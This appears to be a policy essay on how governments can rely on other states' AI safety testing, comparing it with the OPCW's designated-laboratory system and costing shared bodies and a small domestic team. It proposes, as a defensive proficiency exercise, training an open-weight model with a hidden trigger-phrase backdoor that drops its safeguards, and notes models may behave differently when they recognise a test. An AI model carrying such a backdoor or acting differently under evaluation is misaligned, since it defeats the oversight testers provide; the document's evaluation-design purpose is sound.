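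The best case for relying on a single tester is AISI's record. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argued in August 2026 that London was the best place for an independent review of the next alarming model, noting that AISI had published its results on Mythos Preview within a week. AISI also found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 before its 2025 release that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all.

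That record does not show how many vulnerabilities AISI missed, but a second tester would help to estimate the number. Suppose AISI found 12 flaws in a model and the US centre found 10, with six in common. The US centre found half of AISI's flaws, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which puts the total at about 20. Together the two teams found 16, so about four would remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws. Several national institutes also use AISI's Inspect software, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note, so a fault in Inspect could mislead them all in the same way.

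It is often harder to establish which version the tester examined. A foreign government can learn from a test of Mythos 5, for example, what Fable 5 could do without its safeguards, but not how hard those safeguards are to get past. Developers can also change a closed model or its filters after the test. Merchant (2026) warns in *Sovereignty through managed dependence* that the United States could give every other country less capable models than it uses at home.

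A state relying on another's tests can ask the developer to confirm in writing that the version on sale is the one the other state tested, and can rerun a few of the questions through a paid account. Open-weight models are easier to check, because two governments can tell at once whether they have the same model by comparing digital fingerprints of their files.

### Reporting and interests

A week is fast, but AISI can report only on models it receives. When it loses access, as it did twice in 2026, every government that relies on its tests goes without results. The US centre has stopped publishing its research, and CEPA says governments do not want to depend on classified American assessments.

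An agreement between governments could solve part of this. The tester could promise its partners a confidential summary within, say, three days of any result that crosses an agreed danger level, without revealing how it ran the test. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, told CEPA that Britain might even share warnings with China about catastrophic risks, such as a model that could help build a biological weapon.

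Conflicts of interest are harder to resolve. NIST has promised that the US centre will advocate for American interests in the Network, which gives the centre a reason to stress the faults of Chinese models and play down those of American ones. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI could be an honest broker, since it does not belong to either AI superpower. But AISI depends on the goodwill of American companies, and they also want it to help British testing firms win business. The British government thinks their industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. If AISI promoted those firms, other governments would be relying on an institute with a commercial interest in testing.

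A government can use some reports from a tester with a stake in the results. It usually knows what the tester's interests are, so it can give more weight to findings that go against them, such as an American report of a serious fault in an American model. Agreement between two testers with different interests is even stronger evidence.

### Languages and networks

Findings about hacking and weapons apply almost everywhere, because an attacker can use a model in English against a target in any country. Findings about safeguards and everyday behaviour apply less widely. For example, a good score on English tests in London is weak evidence of how a chatbot will treat patients in Hyderabad. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues point out in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) that the AI judges in the Network's test of agents were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India is not a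 member of the Network, so no Indian institute took part in the Telugu and Hindi tests.

AISI's results also depend on the defences in its simulated networks, and a water company running 15-year-old software may be an easier target. A government with weaker networks should treat those results as the least a model could do to them.

Komaitis (2026) argues in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* that a government cannot meaningfully decide how to use AI if it relies entirely on developers or on assessments from elsewhere. This is a strong objection to having no experts at home, but a weaker one to relying on others for tests that need secret knowledge or unreleased models, as long as someone at home can judge the results.

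### How the chemical weapons laboratories do it

States have relied on one another's laboratories for decades under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to chemical plants and to the sites of suspected attacks. If the inspectors need a sample analysed off-site, the OPCW sends it to national laboratories it has approved, called designated laboratories.

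OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) sets out how a laboratory qualifies. It must be accredited to an international quality standard and have taken at least three of the last five official proficiency tests. Its three most recent grades must be all As, or two As and a B. Once qualified, it normally has to take a test at least once a year.

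In each test, a laboratory receives six samples and has 15 days to report which relevant chemicals the organisers have added. Atas notes in slides for a 2026 conference in Türkiye that the usual databases often lack one or two of these chemicals. A laboratory gets an A if it identifies all the relevant chemicals with enough supporting data. It fails if it reports a chemical that is not there or sends its report late.

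The OPCW publishes the grades, even when they embarrass powerful members. Britain's Porton Down and America's Lawrence Livermore each got a B in 2023. Laboratories in India, Japan, Poland and Romania got a C or worse in 2024 or 2025, and these are probably the four that the OPCW had suspended by March 2026. The OPCW does not send real samples to suspended laboratories.

The treaty requires at least two designated laboratories to analyse each real sample. The OPCW splits the sample between them and adds blanks, which contain nothing relevant, and controls, which contain a known chemical. The laboratories do not know which is which.

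This helped after the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018. OPCW inspectors collected their own samples and took portions of Britain's, and the designated laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. Russia's foreign minister then said that a Swiss laboratory had detected a different agent, BZ. The OPCW's director-general replied that a chemical used to make BZ had been in a control sample and had nothing to do with Salisbury.

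By March 2026 the OPCW had designated 29 laboratories in 24 states for environmental samples, up from 22 in 18 states in OPCW (2019). The convention has 193 member states, according to Defence Connect, so 169 have no such laboratory. None of the 24 is in Africa. The other states receive the OPCW's findings, but the OPCW keeps confidential which laboratories did the work. These states have to trust the procedure, but they do not have to trust Britain or Russia, which both have designated laboratories.

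A state that wants its own laboratory can get help. OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* describes an entry-level test and a programme in which paired laboratories exchange staff. States that already have a laboratory value it highly. A British defence science official called the Porton Down laboratory a "sovereign capability", according to WiredGov's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention*.

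### Where the likeness fails

A closed model stays under its developer's control, so two institutes can test the same one only if the developer lets them. The developer can change the model between the two tests, refuse one of the testers or, unless the tester has special protection, read the questions. By contrast, once inspectors have collected a soil sample, the site's owner cannot alter it, and both laboratories receive the same material. The EU can demand access to models on its market, but no treaty gives international inspectors that right.

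A proficiency test also needs a known right answer. The OPCW's organisers know what they put in each sample, but nobody knows everything that Mythos 5 can do. Unlike a soil sample, a model gives results that depend on its tools and token budget, and it may behave differently if it recognises a test.

Some of the OPCW's method would still work with open-weight models, whose copies are more alike than two halves of a soil sample. One institute could train such a model to have a hidden fault, for example dropping its safeguards when a prompt contains a certain phrase. Other institutes would receive the altered model and an unaltered copy as a blank, and would have 15 days to find the fault. An institute that reported a fault in the blank would fail. The results would give relying states their first public evidence of how often each tester misses a fault or raises a false alarm. The Network could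 organise the exercise without asking any developer.

The grades would have to come more often than the OPCW's. The OPCW runs two tests a year, so a chemical laboratory needs at least a year to collect three grades. In AI, the tests can become too easy within that time.

### Proposals for shared testing bodies

Several groups want states to pool their testing. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) proposes an institute for the whole continent that would test African models, study risks in the region and seek enough computing power to evaluate frontier models. It would have little existing work to build on, since only 11 of the 41 African countries in a survey the paper cites showed any activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability.

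Merchant wants Australia to lead joint work within Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. Every member except New Zealand, which is not in the Network, would test the hacking ability of major open models and combine the results with secret intelligence. Their institutes' budgets are very unequal. Merchant puts Canada's at C$10 million a year, which is nearly 50% more than Australia's but about a twelfth of Britain's.

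The broadest proposal is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a joint appeal that the leaders of Finland and Norway organised. It calls for countries in every region to have access to "trusted evaluation", and for UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. Leaders from 21 countries and the European Commission had signed by 22 September, but the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). Komaitis counted more than 30 signatory countries by mid-October.

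*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a more gradual route, in which cooperation between the existing institutes lays the foundations for an agency like the IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites. Komaitis prefers many national and regional centres, with accreditation and comparable tests, to a single global body.

| Body | Members | Budget | Access to closed models | Main threat to independence |
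|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office (already exists) | 27 states | €46.5 million reported | Legal right for models on the EU market | Few experts without ties to developers |
| African institute (Segun and colleagues) | African states | No figure with the proposal | By negotiation | Donors and computing providers |
| Five Eyes group (Merchant) | Four or five states | No figure with the proposal | Begins with open models | American influence |
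| International institution (leaders' call) | UN members | No figure with the proposal | Not specified | Disputes between members |

Sharing would make testing much cheaper for each state. If 20 states split a $10 million annual budget, the same size as the US centre's, each would pay $500,000 a year, a tenth of what Australia spends on its own institute. Start-up money is also available. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offered about $10 million in 2026 for projects on the role of middle powers, including as independent evaluators. Most grants were to be between $100,000 and $2 million, which could pay for a pilot but not a permanent institute.

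Access is less likely to improve. A developer might prefer one agreement with a region to 20 with separate countries, and would find a large market harder to ignore, but it would also worry about its secrets reaching 20 governments. The EU has 27 members and legal backing, but ENISA still got Mythos 5 about three months after Anthropic's first partners.

A shared body is harder for any one government to control, but it can leave most of its members as dependent as before. Adan and colleagues examined the Network's three joint tests and found no record that Kenya or Canada had run a model in any of them. Canada is rich, so a lack of money cannot fully explain this, and either country may have chosen its role. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant lead the work on at least one type of harm, get direct access to models and computing, and have the right to publish separately and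 keep the tools.

Small independent tests need not cost much. Of the 12 African projects that Adan and colleagues reviewed, two were highly independent. One of them, by Sunbird AI in Uganda, studied speech recognition using about 20 hours of computing on a single high-end chip. That computing would cost less than $100 at late-2026 rental prices. But all 12 projects relied on temporary resources. A regional body could help most by paying for permanent staff in several member countries, so that their skills remain available after each project ends.

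### The smallest useful team at home

A state that relies on another's tests needs people who can read a test report, question its method and repeat part of it. The table gives a rough estimate of this work. The estimate assumes about 30 important reports a year, because AISI alone tests about 15 models and other institutes and developers publish results too.

| Work | Assumption | Person-days a year |
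|---|---|---|
| Reading reports | 30 reports, two people for three days each | 180 |
| Questioning the tester | 10 reports, five days each | 50 |
| Repeating part of a test | Six models, two engineers for 20 days each | 240 |
| Checking local languages | Four rounds of 20 days | 80 |
| Advising ministers and maintaining secure systems | Three days a week | 150 |
| Total | | 700 |

Three or four people, each working 200 days a year, could do this. But they would have to cover too many subjects, and one resignation could stop the work. Six is a more realistic minimum: two engineers who can run agents, a security specialist, a statistician, a biologist or chemist, and a head who deals with foreign institutes and ministers. The state can pay native speakers by the hour to mark answers. At least two of the six should have clearances so allies can send them confidential results.

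Six people would cost $2.1 million a year at the American figure of $350,000 each. At the average for Britain's technology department, their pay alone would be about £500,000 a year. Renting a server to test six open-weight models the size of GLM-5.2 for two weeks each would add $42,000 to $77,000.

The team can repeat a test in full only if it can get both the model and the tasks. For a closed model, it can at least run the public questions through a paid account. If a tester reports a 70% success rate and the team repeats 40 tasks chosen at random, its result can differ from 70% by chance, usually by up to 14 percentage points, so only a large error would stand out. Comparing the two sets of transcripts task by task reveals more, because it can show that one tester counted refusals as failures or cut the answers short.

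A government could manage with two people if it dropped the repeat tests and the language checks. They could still notice a small token budget or a missing margin of error in another state's report. But people who never run tests will struggle to tell a faulty run from a weak model, and foreign institutes will have less reason to take their questions seriously.

A friendly institute could cheaply check whether the team is good enough by adapting the OPCW's use of planted chemicals. It could send the team a test report with several deliberate mistakes and count how many the team finds in 15 days.
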